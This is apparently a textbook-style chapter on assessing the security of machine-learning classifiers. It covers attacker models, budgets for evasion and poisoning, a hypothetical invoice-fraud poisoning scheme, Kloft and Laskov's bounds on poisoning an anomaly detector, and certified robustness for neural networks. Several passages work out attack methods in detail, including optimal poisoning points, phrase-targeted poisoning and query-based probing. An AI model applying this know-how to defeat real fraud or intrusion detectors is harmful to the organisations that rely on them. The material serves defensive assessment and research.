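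The attack budgets in research papers were often unrealistic too. Eight of eleven black-box evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents gave a limit in that range. Another 36.5% allowed no queries, about 15% allowed fewer than 100, and about 15% set no limit. Based on all the answers, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible on roughly 24% of the systems. For poisoning, 13 of 16 papers assumed that the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of respondents took a share in that range from public sources, and 30.3% used no public data.

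These figures are self-reported. The researchers recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and about a fifth of them skipped the questions about queries and public data. Data from a public source is only a rough stand-in for data that an attacker can alter, because some sources are well guarded. The figures also cover only access by outsiders, not what an employee could do. Grosse and colleagues nevertheless found that each of the six kinds of attack they studied was possible on some systems, so their results justify checking budgets but not dismissing a whole class of attack.

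### Describing the attacker

Once the assessor has selected an attack, they can describe the attacker using the framework that Biggio, Fumera and Roli published in 2014. The description covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The first three make up the threat model, and the strategy follows from them because the framework assumes a rational attacker.

Biggio and colleagues express the attacker's **goal** as an objective function, a number that the attacker tries to make as large or as small as possible. A spammer who wants to get any spam delivered tries to maximise the share of spam that the filter misclassifies. Someone who wants to reconstruct one person's fingerprint from a login system's answers tries to minimise the number of queries needed. To write the goal as a number, the assessor has to decide what counts as success before seeing any results.

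**Knowledge** has five items:

1. the training data;
2. the features that the classifier uses;
3. the learning algorithm and the type of function it produces;
4. the trained function itself, with its parameters, such as the weight of each word;
5. the feedback the attacker gets from the classifier, such as its decisions on test inputs.

An attacker can know any of these fully, partly or not at all, so "black-box" and "white-box" are abbreviations for certain combinations.

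The assessor describes the attacker's **capability** by stating four things: whether the attacker influences the training data or only the inputs at test time; whether and how far the attack changes the class priors, the shares of legitimate and malicious examples; how many examples of each class the attacker controls, and which ones; and which features the attacker can change and by how much, given the constraints of the application. For example, if 100 attack emails marked as spam join a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, the attacker controls 1% of the data, all of it in the spam class, and raises the share of spam from 50% to 50.5%.

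**Strategy** records what the attacker does within those limits, in three quantities: how the class priors change, what fraction of each class the attack affects, and how the attack changes the features. If A is the set of attacks within the attacker's capability, K the attacker's knowledge and g(a) the value of the goal after attack a, the attacker chooses

a* = the a in A that maximises E[g(a) | K],

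where E[g(a) | K] is the result the attacker expects, given K. An attacker with full knowledge can calculate g(a) exactly and pick the attack that really is best. One with partial knowledge may pick an attack that looks better than it is. With the same capability, full knowledge therefore never leads to less damage than partial knowledge, provided that the assessor finds the best attack in each case.

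An assessor can first test the system against a fully informed attacker, because a system that withstands this attacker also withstands a less informed one with the same capability. If the system fails, the assessor still has to find out whether an attacker with realistic knowledge could do the same damage. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence which stops only poorly informed attackers is still useful, because most attackers are poorly informed.

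Biggio and colleagues advise assuming as little secrecy as possible when deciding what an attacker could realistically know. For each of the five items, the assessor can ask who already has the information, how an outsider might approximate it, and whether the owner could change it after a leak. Many models are less secret than their owners think. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents adapt models from third parties, and an attacker may be able to obtain the same starting model. An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data and develop the attack on it, since inputs that fool one model often fool another.

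### Limits on features and limits on objects

The fourth item of capability causes the most trouble. A classifier receives a feature vector, which is a list of numbers that a program computes from a real object such as an email or an app. A simulation can easily change these numbers directly, but a real attacker usually has to change the object and accept the numbers that result. Many feature vectors correspond to no object that could exist. In network traffic, for instance, total bytes, number of packets and average packet size depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change just one of them.

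*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2020) sets four conditions for an attacker's change to a real object. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the changed object must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any preprocessing before classification. A change can also have side effects. An attacker who copies harmless code into a malicious app to add one innocent-looking feature also adds everything else in that code, some of which may look suspicious.

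Limits on features alone can therefore make a system look weaker than it is, by allowing attacks that nobody could carry out, or stronger than it is, by excluding large changes that are easy to make. The exception is an attacker who has broken into the database where a company stores its computed features and can change the numbers one by one.

### A hypothetical example: screening invoices for fraud

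Suppose a company receives 20,000 invoices a month through a website for suppliers. A program reads the amount, date and text from each invoice, and another combines them with the supplier's history into 25 features. A classifier uses these features to score the invoice. A clerk examines invoices with high scores, and the company pays the rest after 14 days. Invoices above €5,000 also need a purchase order, which only the company can issue. Every month, the company retrains the classifier on the last twelve months of invoices, 240,000 in all. Clerks have marked 1,200 of these (0.5%) as fraudulent. Invoices that nobody disputes count as legitimate.

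The map of this system has one boundary at the website, where anything may arrive, and another around the firm that supplies the text-reading program. A third separates the clerks, whose decisions become training labels, from the data scientists. The map also shows that a false invoice that gets through becomes a training example of a legitimate invoice, a weakness that testing the classifier alone would miss.

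The assessor now reviews the candidate attacks. A clerk could redirect a supplier's payments to another bank account, but this bypasses the classifier and belongs in an ordinary security review. Copying the classifier would take thousands of invoices and gain a supplier little. Flooding the clerks with suspicious invoices would mostly delay the attacker's own payments. The two remaining attacks are feasible and profitable. A single supplier could bill for work never done and word the invoices so that the classifier gives them low scores. A ring of five suppliers could first poison the training data with genuine small invoices that contain the phrase "emergency repair", then submit false invoices containing the same phrase.

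| | Single supplier | Ring of five suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Maximise the money paid on false invoices in a year | Maximise the money paid on false "emergency repair" invoices in the three months after a year of poisoning |
| **Knowledge:** training data | Own 60 past invoices | Own 300 past invoices |
| Features | Guesses 10 of 25 | All 25, from a former clerk |
| Algorithm | Known | Known, including monthly retraining |
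| Parameters | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feedback | Payment after 14 days, or a clerk's call | The same, on five accounts |
| **Capability:** influence | Test time, apart from false invoices that later enter the training data | Training time, then test time |
| Class priors | Practically unchanged | Share of fraud in the training data falls from 0.500% to 0.498% |
| Examples controlled | 24 false invoices a year | 1,200 genuine invoices in a year, then 30 false ones |
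| Changeable features | Amount up to €5,000, date and wording; not the supplier's age or payment history | The same, but the 1,200 must be for real work |
| **Strategy:** class priors | No deliberate change | Adds only legitimate examples |
| Fraction affected | All 24 false invoices | 0.5% of the training data, then all 30 false invoices |
| Feature changes | Picks the amount and wording that score lowest on a substitute classifier | Puts the phrase in every invoice |

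The attacker's budgets are based on the map. A supplier that normally sends a few invoices a month can add perhaps two false ones a month, or 24 a year, without attracting attention. Each false invoice also serves as a query, since the supplier learns whether the company pays it. At this rate, making the 100 to 1,000 queries that most black-box evasion papers assume would take about 4 to 42 years. The purchase-order rule caps the damage at 24 × €5,000 = €120,000 a year, however badly the classifier performs.

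The ring adds 100 genuine invoices a month, or 1,200 a year, which gives it 0.5% of the training data. To control 10%, as in most poisoning papers, it would need more than 24,000 invoices, which is more than the company receives from all its suppliers in a month. But a small share can be enough if the attacker concentrates it on one phrase. Suppose that 400 invoices in the training data contained "emergency repair" before the attack and that 40 of them were fraudulent, a rate of 10%. If all 1,200 added invoices contain the phrase, the rate falls to 40 in 1,600, or 2.5%. Measuring how far this lowers the scores of the false invoices requires a simulation.

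The assessor can also check whether the attack would be profitable. If the ring loses €10 on each small genuine job, the poisoning costs €12,000, which six false invoices of €2,000 would recover. If the attack cost ten times as much, 30 invoices of that size would not cover it.

To test a worst case, the assessor changes the five knowledge rows to "known" and leaves the capability rows unchanged. A single supplier who has obtained a copy of the classifier can try 10,000 versions of an invoice on it before sending one, but can still send only 24 false invoices a year and cannot alter the company's records. The assessor should also vary the budgets, which are estimates, for example by testing rings of two, five and ten suppliers.

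### Errors in setting the limits

Assessors sometimes borrow a perturbation limit from image research. A common limit allows the attacker to change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so that people do not notice the difference. Applied to invoice amounts on a scale from €0 to €50,000, this rule would allow changes of up to about €1,570. It would exclude lowering a false invoice from €4,900 to €2,400, although nothing prevents the supplier from doing this. On a scale of 0 to 20 years for the age of the business relationship, the same rule would allow the supplier to add more than seven months, which is impossible because the start date is in the company's own records.

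The rule is questionable even for images. Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most work on defences against small perturbations did not address any specific security concern, since real attackers are seldom restricted to changes that nobody can see. Apruzzese and colleagues note that this critique deals mostly with computer vision and papers from before 2018. But *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds it unclear how the standard test, which measures accuracy on slightly modified test images, applies to deployed vision systems or to other fields.

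Another error is to assume secrecy without a reason. The invoice company might assume that attackers don't know the features because it has never published them. But attackers could learn about them from clerks who change jobs or from software firms that advertise what their products check, and a supplier whose invoices are always paid late above a certain amount can guess that the amount matters. If the assessor still wants to rely on a secret, the description should state who holds it and what would happen if it leaked.

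The assessor may also choose a budget that suits the defence. Suppose the company installs a training method that tolerates up to 240 poisoned invoices, or 0.1% of the training data, and the assessor tests it with 240. The defence passes, but the ring in the example can send 1,200. The assessor can prevent this by deriving the budget from the attacker's access and costs before looking at the defence, and then testing with larger budgets to find where the defence fails.

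## Deriving the worst attack and a limit on its damage

Once the assessor has described the attacker, it is sometimes possible to work out mathematically which attack does the most damage within that description, and how much. Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. Write down the learning algorithm and the attack as mathematical processes, including what the attacker wants and knows.
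2. State the limits on the attacker, such as the share of traffic that the attacker controls.
3. Find the attack that gains the most within those limits, by proof or by numerical search.
4. Derive a limit on what this attack gains, or on the effort it takes.

The first two steps largely overlap with the later framework of Biggio and colleagues, who took the idea of writing the attacker's goal as an objective function from Laskov and Kloft. The methods differ in the last step, where Laskov and Kloft derive a limit on the attack's damage and Biggio and colleagues measure the result of a simulated attack.

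Kloft and Laskov (2010) argue in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that experiments cannot establish security, which is why they want a proof. Security concerns events that could happen, whether or not they happen on average, so even if a thousand simulated attacks fail, the next one may succeed. Kloft and Laskov do not expect a proof that covers every attack in all circumstances, so they analyse one kind of attack on one learning algorithm. Their method is general, but each result applies only to the attack and algorithm analysed.

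### A detector that learns from what it accepts

The worked example is an anomaly detector, which, like the network monitor PAYL, learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever deviates. The detector represents each incoming web request as a list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space. It computes the mean c of its training points and flags a new point x if the distance from x to c exceeds a radius r. It therefore accepts any point within a ball of radius r around c.

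The detector keeps learning because traffic changes over time. It updates the mean with each point it accepts and discards the points it flags. The operator sets the radius, and it stays fixed because attackers could also poison a radius that the detector adjusted itself.

The attacker wants the detector to accept one malicious request, A, which lies outside the ball. The attacker can send new points but cannot change or delete old ones. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and always knows the current mean, because anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate the mean. The attacker sends points that the detector accepts and that move the ball towards A, until A lies inside it.

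Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r,

where c₀ is the mean before the attack, cᵢ is the mean after i attack points, and a is a vector of length 1 that points from c₀ towards A. D counts only movement towards A and expresses it in radii. If A starts four radii from the mean, the attacker needs D = 3, because the edge of the ball then just reaches A.

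### The best attack and how far it gets

An attack point farther than r from the current mean achieves nothing, because the detector discards it. A useful attack point therefore has the form c + b, where b is a step of length r or less. Adding this point moves the mean by b divided by the number of points in the mean, and only the part of b that points towards A counts. That part is largest when the whole step points towards A and has the full length r. The best attack point is

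x = c + r·a,

which lies on the edge of the ball on the side facing A. The ball then moves slightly, and the attacker can place the next point slightly farther out.

How far this gets the attacker depends on whether the detector forgets old data. Suppose it starts with n normal points and keeps everything. The attacker's i-th point is then one of n + i points, so it moves the mean by r/(n + i). The displacement after i points is

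D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially with the distance to cover. Kloft and Laskov credit this optimistic result to a 2006 analysis by Nelson and Joseph and prove it differently.

A detector that keeps everything also adapts ever more slowly to honest changes in traffic, so operators usually prefer a window of fixed size n. In the simplest version, the detector makes room for each new point by removing a point located at the current mean. A new point then always has the weight 1/n, however long the attack has lasted. Each attack point moves the mean by r/n, which gives

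D = i/n,

and the attacker needs only nD points. For n = 1,000, the two formulas give these numbers of attack points:

| Displacement needed | All data kept (at least) | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 |

The first row matters most in practice, because none of the real exploits that Kloft and Laskov later tested needed a displacement above 0.18. Over that distance, the attacker needs only about 10% more points if the detector keeps all the data. A larger window gives proportionally more protection but slows the detector's adaptation by the same factor.

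Other rules for removing points do not protect the detector. If it removes a random point, the expected displacement is still i/n. Kloft and Laskov extend their pessimistic conclusion to a window that drops its oldest point. Here the attacker does better at first, because the detector is dropping normal points from before the attack, which does not undo any of the attacker's progress. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 694 points to reach a displacement of 1, instead of 1,000.

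Kloft and Laskov expected more from a rule that removes the old point nearest to the new one, since this keeps the window diverse. The best attack on this rule has no simple formula. For each old point, the attacker computes the most useful position from which a new point would push it out, and picks the best of these positions. They could not prove anything about a long series of such attacks, so they simulated 500 attack points against a window of 100. The attack again progressed linearly, and it was faster in spaces with more dimensions. In high dimensions, the rule was less secure than the simplest version.

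### An attacker who controls only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has supplied all the new points. In practice, normal requests keep arriving and pull the mean back. Let v be the attacker's share of the traffic, and suppose that normal points average out at the original mean. With probability v, the next point comes from the attacker and adds 1/n to D. With probability 1 − v, it is a normal point, which on average reduces D by D/n. The expected change is

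(v − (1 − v)D)/n.

The pull of the normal traffic grows with the displacement, until at D = v/(1 − v) it cancels the attack. The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attacker continues. A share v of 5% gives a limit of 0.053, 20% gives 0.25, and 50% gives 1. To reach D, the attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D). The displacement of 3 that took 3,000 points under full control therefore requires at least three quarters of all traffic.

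Kloft and Laskov rightly call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one. But it limits only the average displacement, and they themselves argued that security is not about averages. In a small window, chance alone can push the displacement past the limit. They also derived a bound on the variance. For a window of 1,000 and a share of 5%, it allows a long-run standard deviation of about 0.024, almost half the limit. With a window of 100,000, that figure falls to about 0.0024. In their simulation with a window of this size, the displacement closely followed the formula.

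The derivation also assumes that the detector accepts every normal point. In fact, as the ball moves, some normal points on the far side fall outside it. The detector flags and discards them, so they no longer pull the mean back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of normal points that the detector flags exceeds a cap α, the operator restores an earlier, safe state of the detector. While the false-alarm rate stays below the cap, at least a share 1 − α of normal points still counts. The loss of points on the far side can shift the average contribution of normal traffic towards A by at most α. Balancing the two forces again gives

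expected D ≤ (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

If no false alarms are allowed, this equals the earlier limit. With v = 5%, allowing a false alarm rate of up to 0.5% raises the limit from 0.053 to 0.058.

This version also requires normal data to scatter symmetrically along the line towards A. Kloft and Laskov consider only attackers who gain as much as they can with each point, so an attacker who plans ahead, for example by staying just under the cap, might do better. An attacker could also exploit the safeguard itself by deliberately pushing the false-alarm rate over the cap, which would keep the detector from adapting. The analysis does not cover this attack on availability.

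### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 normal web requests recorded at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST and 69 attacks from 20 classes of exploit. They generated the attacks with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. The detector represented each request by its three-byte sequences. They trained it on 1,000 normal requests and set the radius so that it flagged 0.1% of normal traffic.

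The exploits lay close to the ball, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside its edge. Kloft and Laskov used these distances in the formula D/(1 + D) to calculate the critical share of traffic for each class, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. It was above 13% for 15 of the 20 classes and below 10% for the other five.

They then simulated the attack for the most distant exploit, which targets a Microsoft web server through a feature called WebDAV. The predicted threshold was 15.2% of the traffic, and the attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% and succeeded at 16%. The journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012), adds the closest exploit, with a predicted threshold of 5.5%. That attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

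These are good predictions for a theory with so many simplifications, although the researchers checked only two of the 20 thresholds. The thresholds also slightly overstate the defender's security, because their formula ignores the false-alarm cap. With the cap of 0.5% that Kloft and Laskov recommend, the full bound rules out success, on average, only up to shares of 14.8% and 5.0%. Both failed attacks used shares below these limits.

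How hard it is for an attacker to supply 5% or 15% of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov suggest that generating that much traffic on a very busy site would cost too much. But their recording contained only 145,069 requests in ten days, or about 14,500 a day. An attacker would have had to add about 840 requests a day to make up 5.5% of the total, or about 2,600 to make up 15.2%. One computer can easily send that many. The proof's conclusion depends on the attacker's share staying below a certain level, which the operator has to ensure by other means.

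The researchers also tried the attack with full control of the traffic, this time building actual requests. This was harder than moving points in a simulation, because most points in the space correspond to no possible sequence of bytes. They approximated the best attack points by joining pieces of normal requests in suitable proportions. An attacker could hide the result in a part of the message that web servers ignore. Against a window of 250 requests with the nearest-point rule, the attacker had to replace 2% to 35% of the window, depending on the exploit. The attack progressed about half as fast as the formula for the simplest window predicts, and Kloft and Laskov attribute the difference to these approximations.

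Their bounds ignore such obstacles and so overestimate the attacker. Kloft and Laskov consider this acceptable in a security analysis, where the problem would be underestimating the attacker. An upper limit that covers impossible attack points as well as possible ones is still valid, though it may be higher than necessary.

### Other early results and the assumptions behind them

Several other researchers had derived limits on attacks or defences before 2012, with different assumptions about what the two sides know and do.

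**Malicious errors in the training data.** Kearns and Li proved the oldest of these results in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. They showed that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if the attacker controls more than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. Their proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart.

Suppose there are two rules for what counts as spam. Under the first, messages of type u are spam and messages of type w are legitimate, and under the second it is the other way round. A third type, v, is spam under both. Suppose the first rule is true, and 10% of spam is type u and 90% is type v. An attacker who controls one eleventh of the spam examples makes them all type w. The learner then sees 9.1% u, 9.1% w and 81.8% v. If the second rule were true and the attacker inserted u instead, the learner would see the same percentages. The attacker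 can do the same with the legitimate examples. Whatever the learner concludes about u and w, it will misclassify 10% of the spam or of the legitimate mail in one of the two situations, and more data or computing time cannot prevent this. Here ε is 0.1, so the attacker's share, ε/(1 + ε), is one eleventh.

Kearns and Li assume the worst case. They choose the rules and the mix of messages to suit the attacker, who also has unlimited computing power and knows the learner's internal state. The result therefore limits what a designer can guarantee for all possible data. A particular filter on one company's mail may withstand far more poisoning, or fail with less because its algorithm is poor.

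Theorists are still working out how much the details of the attacker's control matter. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare an attacker who may corrupt a random subset of the examples with one who sees the whole dataset first and chooses which examples to corrupt. The difference hardly matters for a learner with unlimited time, or for efficient algorithms that must work on any distribution of data.

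If the distribution is fixed and known, however, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues construct learning tasks in which an efficient algorithm tolerates a certain rate of corruption when the corrupted examples are a random subset. When the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing, even at a small fraction of that rate. The proof uses the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The tasks are artificial, but the result is a good reason to state both how many training examples an attacker controls and which ones.

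**The classification game.** In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs. For naive Bayes filters, they derived the spammer's best way to modify messages and then a filter that anticipates these modifications. Kloft and Laskov point out that the analysis covers only one move by each side and puts no limit on the attacker's gain. Once the filter changes, the spammer can change tactics again.

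A fuller analysis would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper on the same problem, explains that computing an equilibrium becomes too complex in games as general as this one. The other limiting assumption is that the spammer knows the classifier perfectly.

**Queries needed for evasion.** Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a cheap input that gets through. Their attacker starts from an ideal message xᴬ, such as the unaltered advertisement, and pays for every departure from it:

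cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. They showed that for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

Linear classifiers are easy to probe because the attacker only has to find the best single feature to change. Suppose a message scores 6 points above the threshold. Each unit of change to the first feature lowers the score by 2 points and takes 1 unit of effort, while each unit of change to the second lowers it by 3 points and takes 2 units of effort. Evasion then takes 3 units of effort with the first feature alone, 4 with the second alone, and something in between with any mixture. For each feature, the attacker can find the point at which the decision changes by repeatedly halving the range, and ten queries narrow about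 a thousand possible values down to one. For the 25 features in the invoice example, this takes 250 queries, more than ten years' worth for the dishonest supplier.

The analysis depends on a cost function that lets the attacker change every feature independently, with each unit of change adding a fixed amount. This is wrong for network traffic, whose features are interdependent. The classifier must also stay the same while the attacker probes it. Vorobeychik and Li's *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* later extended the result from linear classifiers to any classifier that an algorithm can learn efficiently.

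In 2012, Michael Brückner, Christian Kanzow and Tobias Scheffer returned to the study of equilibria, using a more tractable game called a prediction game. The learner chooses a classifier at the same time as the attacker chooses how to change the data. Their interests need not be exactly opposed, since a spammer wants to sell something and does not profit from every error the filter makes. The researchers identified conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium and gave algorithms that find the corresponding classifier.

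Uniqueness matters because a learner that prepares for one equilibrium may do badly if the attacker plays another. The conditions for uniqueness restrict both sides' cost functions, and the learner must know the attacker's cost function. The assumption of simultaneous moves is the most doubtful for an assessment, because a spammer who can send test messages to a deployed filter can move second.

### Proof and experiment

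In 2014, Biggio and colleagues responded to the case for analytical methods by arguing that these methods require a full mathematical model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very difficult to develop for a real application. They concede that their own alternative, simulation, also has an intrinsic weakness, because its results depend on the data.

The work of Kloft and Laskov partly supports them. Although a detector that compares distances from a mean is about as simple as a learning system can be, they had to use simulation for one rule of removing old points and assume symmetrical data for the version with a false-alarm cap. More complicated learners are harder still to analyse. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, noted that earlier studies of poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detectors. They attacked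 support vector machines, a widely used kind of classifier, by searching numerically for the most damaging training point. The third step of the method allows such a search. But unless the search provably finds the best attack, the assessor learns only that the worst damage is at least as large as the damage found, and without the fourth step the assessment is still a simulation.

Later researchers found ways to get a limit without solving the whole problem by hand. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied defenders who remove outliers from the training data and then train as usual. For a given dataset, their method computes an approximate upper bound on the loss that a broad family of poisoning attacks can cause, along with an attack that nearly reaches the bound. The closer the attack comes to the bound, the less uncertainty remains about the worst case within that family. Other researchers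 have since proved limits for some neural networks, which are far too complicated for a derivation like the one above.

Kloft and Laskov rightly object to relying on experiments, but they too needed an experiment, the runs at 14% and 16%, to check whether their assumptions matched real web traffic closely enough.

An assessor can sometimes derive a useful limit without modelling the learner. For example, the cap of €120,000 a year on the dishonest supplier's gains is based on the purchase-order rule and the estimate of 24 false invoices, and is as reliable as they are.

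## Certificates for neural networks and their training data

A neural network computes its output in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and the most common kind then replaces a negative sum with zero, a step called ReLU. A network that classifies photographs may have millions of weights, and no short formula describes the best attack on it.

Researchers can still prove narrower claims, usually by having a computer do most of the proof. A certificate against test-time attacks typically covers one input and every altered version of it within a stated distance. A certificate against poisoning covers one prediction and every change to the training data up to a stated number of examples. Researchers usually summarize the results as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a certificate holds.

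### Following intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation calculates how far each neuron's value can move when the input moves. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Two neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the network accepts the input if h₁ − h₂ − 0.05 is positive. Since x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. The output is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.05 = −0.05. This bound is negative, so the method yields no certificate.

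However, no attack exists, because x₁ cancels out and the output is 2x₂ − 0.05, which is at least 0.15. The bound is too loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6. A verifier can tighten it by splitting the range of x₁. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.4, so the output is at least 0.05. The other half of the range gives the same bound, and the two halves together make a certificate. This procedure is called branch and bound. More advanced verifiers also carry linear formulas through the network instead of intervals, so x₁ would have cancelled out in their bound.

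Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may fail to certify a safe input. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that exact verification is NP-hard and that the running time of complete verifiers can grow exponentially.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on problems that each consist of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built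 it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Most of the networks were small. Two image classifiers that used the transformer design, which is also behind modern language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The largest network had 138 million, but in some of its problems the attacker could change only one pixel.

Time limits also make certified accuracy hard to interpret. Konstantin Kaulen contributed problems from six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to certify. He first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 test cases, and 2,994 runs ended without an answer. Two of his networks classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of cases undecided, so the true share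 of images that withstand every permitted change is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The wider network has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% undecided, so its true share is between 60.3% and 74.6%. Because these ranges overlap, the figures don't show which network is more secure.

An assessor can lower the upper end of such a range by attacking the network. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that had a certified accuracy of 65.1% for the same pixel changes. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, it still classified 68.4% of the images correctly, so its true accuracy under these changes is between 65.1% and 68.4%. A missing certificate is poor evidence that a network is weak. Melis and colleagues also tested a network trained only on attacked images, without regard to certification. It did better against AutoAttack, at 72.4%, but the verifier could not certify any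 of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the inside of the network. They add random noise to the input many times, run the network on each noisy copy and return the most frequent class. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change of length less than

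R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and length means ordinary Euclidean distance, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker with this budget could change one pixel by 163 of 255 levels, or 100 pixels by 16 levels each.

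The proof for two classes covers every classifier that returns the top class with probability p_A before the input is shifted by a distance d. The shift lowers this probability most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, where it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the majority changes. Since every other classifier does at least as well, the result holds for a network of any size or design.

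The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. It also requires an estimate of p_A, for which Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the method cannot certify a radius much above 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

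An ordinary prediction uses far fewer copies, and the system abstains if the vote is too close. An attacker can make it abstain by finding a change within the certified radius that brings the vote near a tie, so a certificate of integrity does not rule out an attack on availability.

### Certified and ordinary accuracy

A third approach limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output never moves farther than the input does. If the sign of such an output decides the class and its value is 0.3, no input change of length below 0.3 can alter the class. Unlike a certificate from smoothing, this one is certain and needs no sampling.

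Smoothing has also improved. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 and 32.7% on ImageNet at larger distances. The table lists recent results alongside accuracy without an attack.

| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
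| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels per pixel | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per pixel | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.75 | Up to 85.4% | 44.3% | *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* |
| ImageNet | Distance 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
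| ImageNet | Distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Distance 1.5 | Up to 72.3% | 32.7% | *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* |

At 8 levels per pixel, SortNet, an older network with a special design, still has a higher figure, 40.4%. On ImageNet at distance 1, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 37% in 2019, compared with 57% accuracy without an attack. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that methods using diffusion models, a type of image generator, certify the most on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

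### Certificates against poisoned training data

The bounds that Kloft and Laskov derived in 2010 depend on how their detector learns. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) present a certificate that works for almost any learner. They divide the training data into k separate parts, train one classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on its content alone, so adding or removing an example affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

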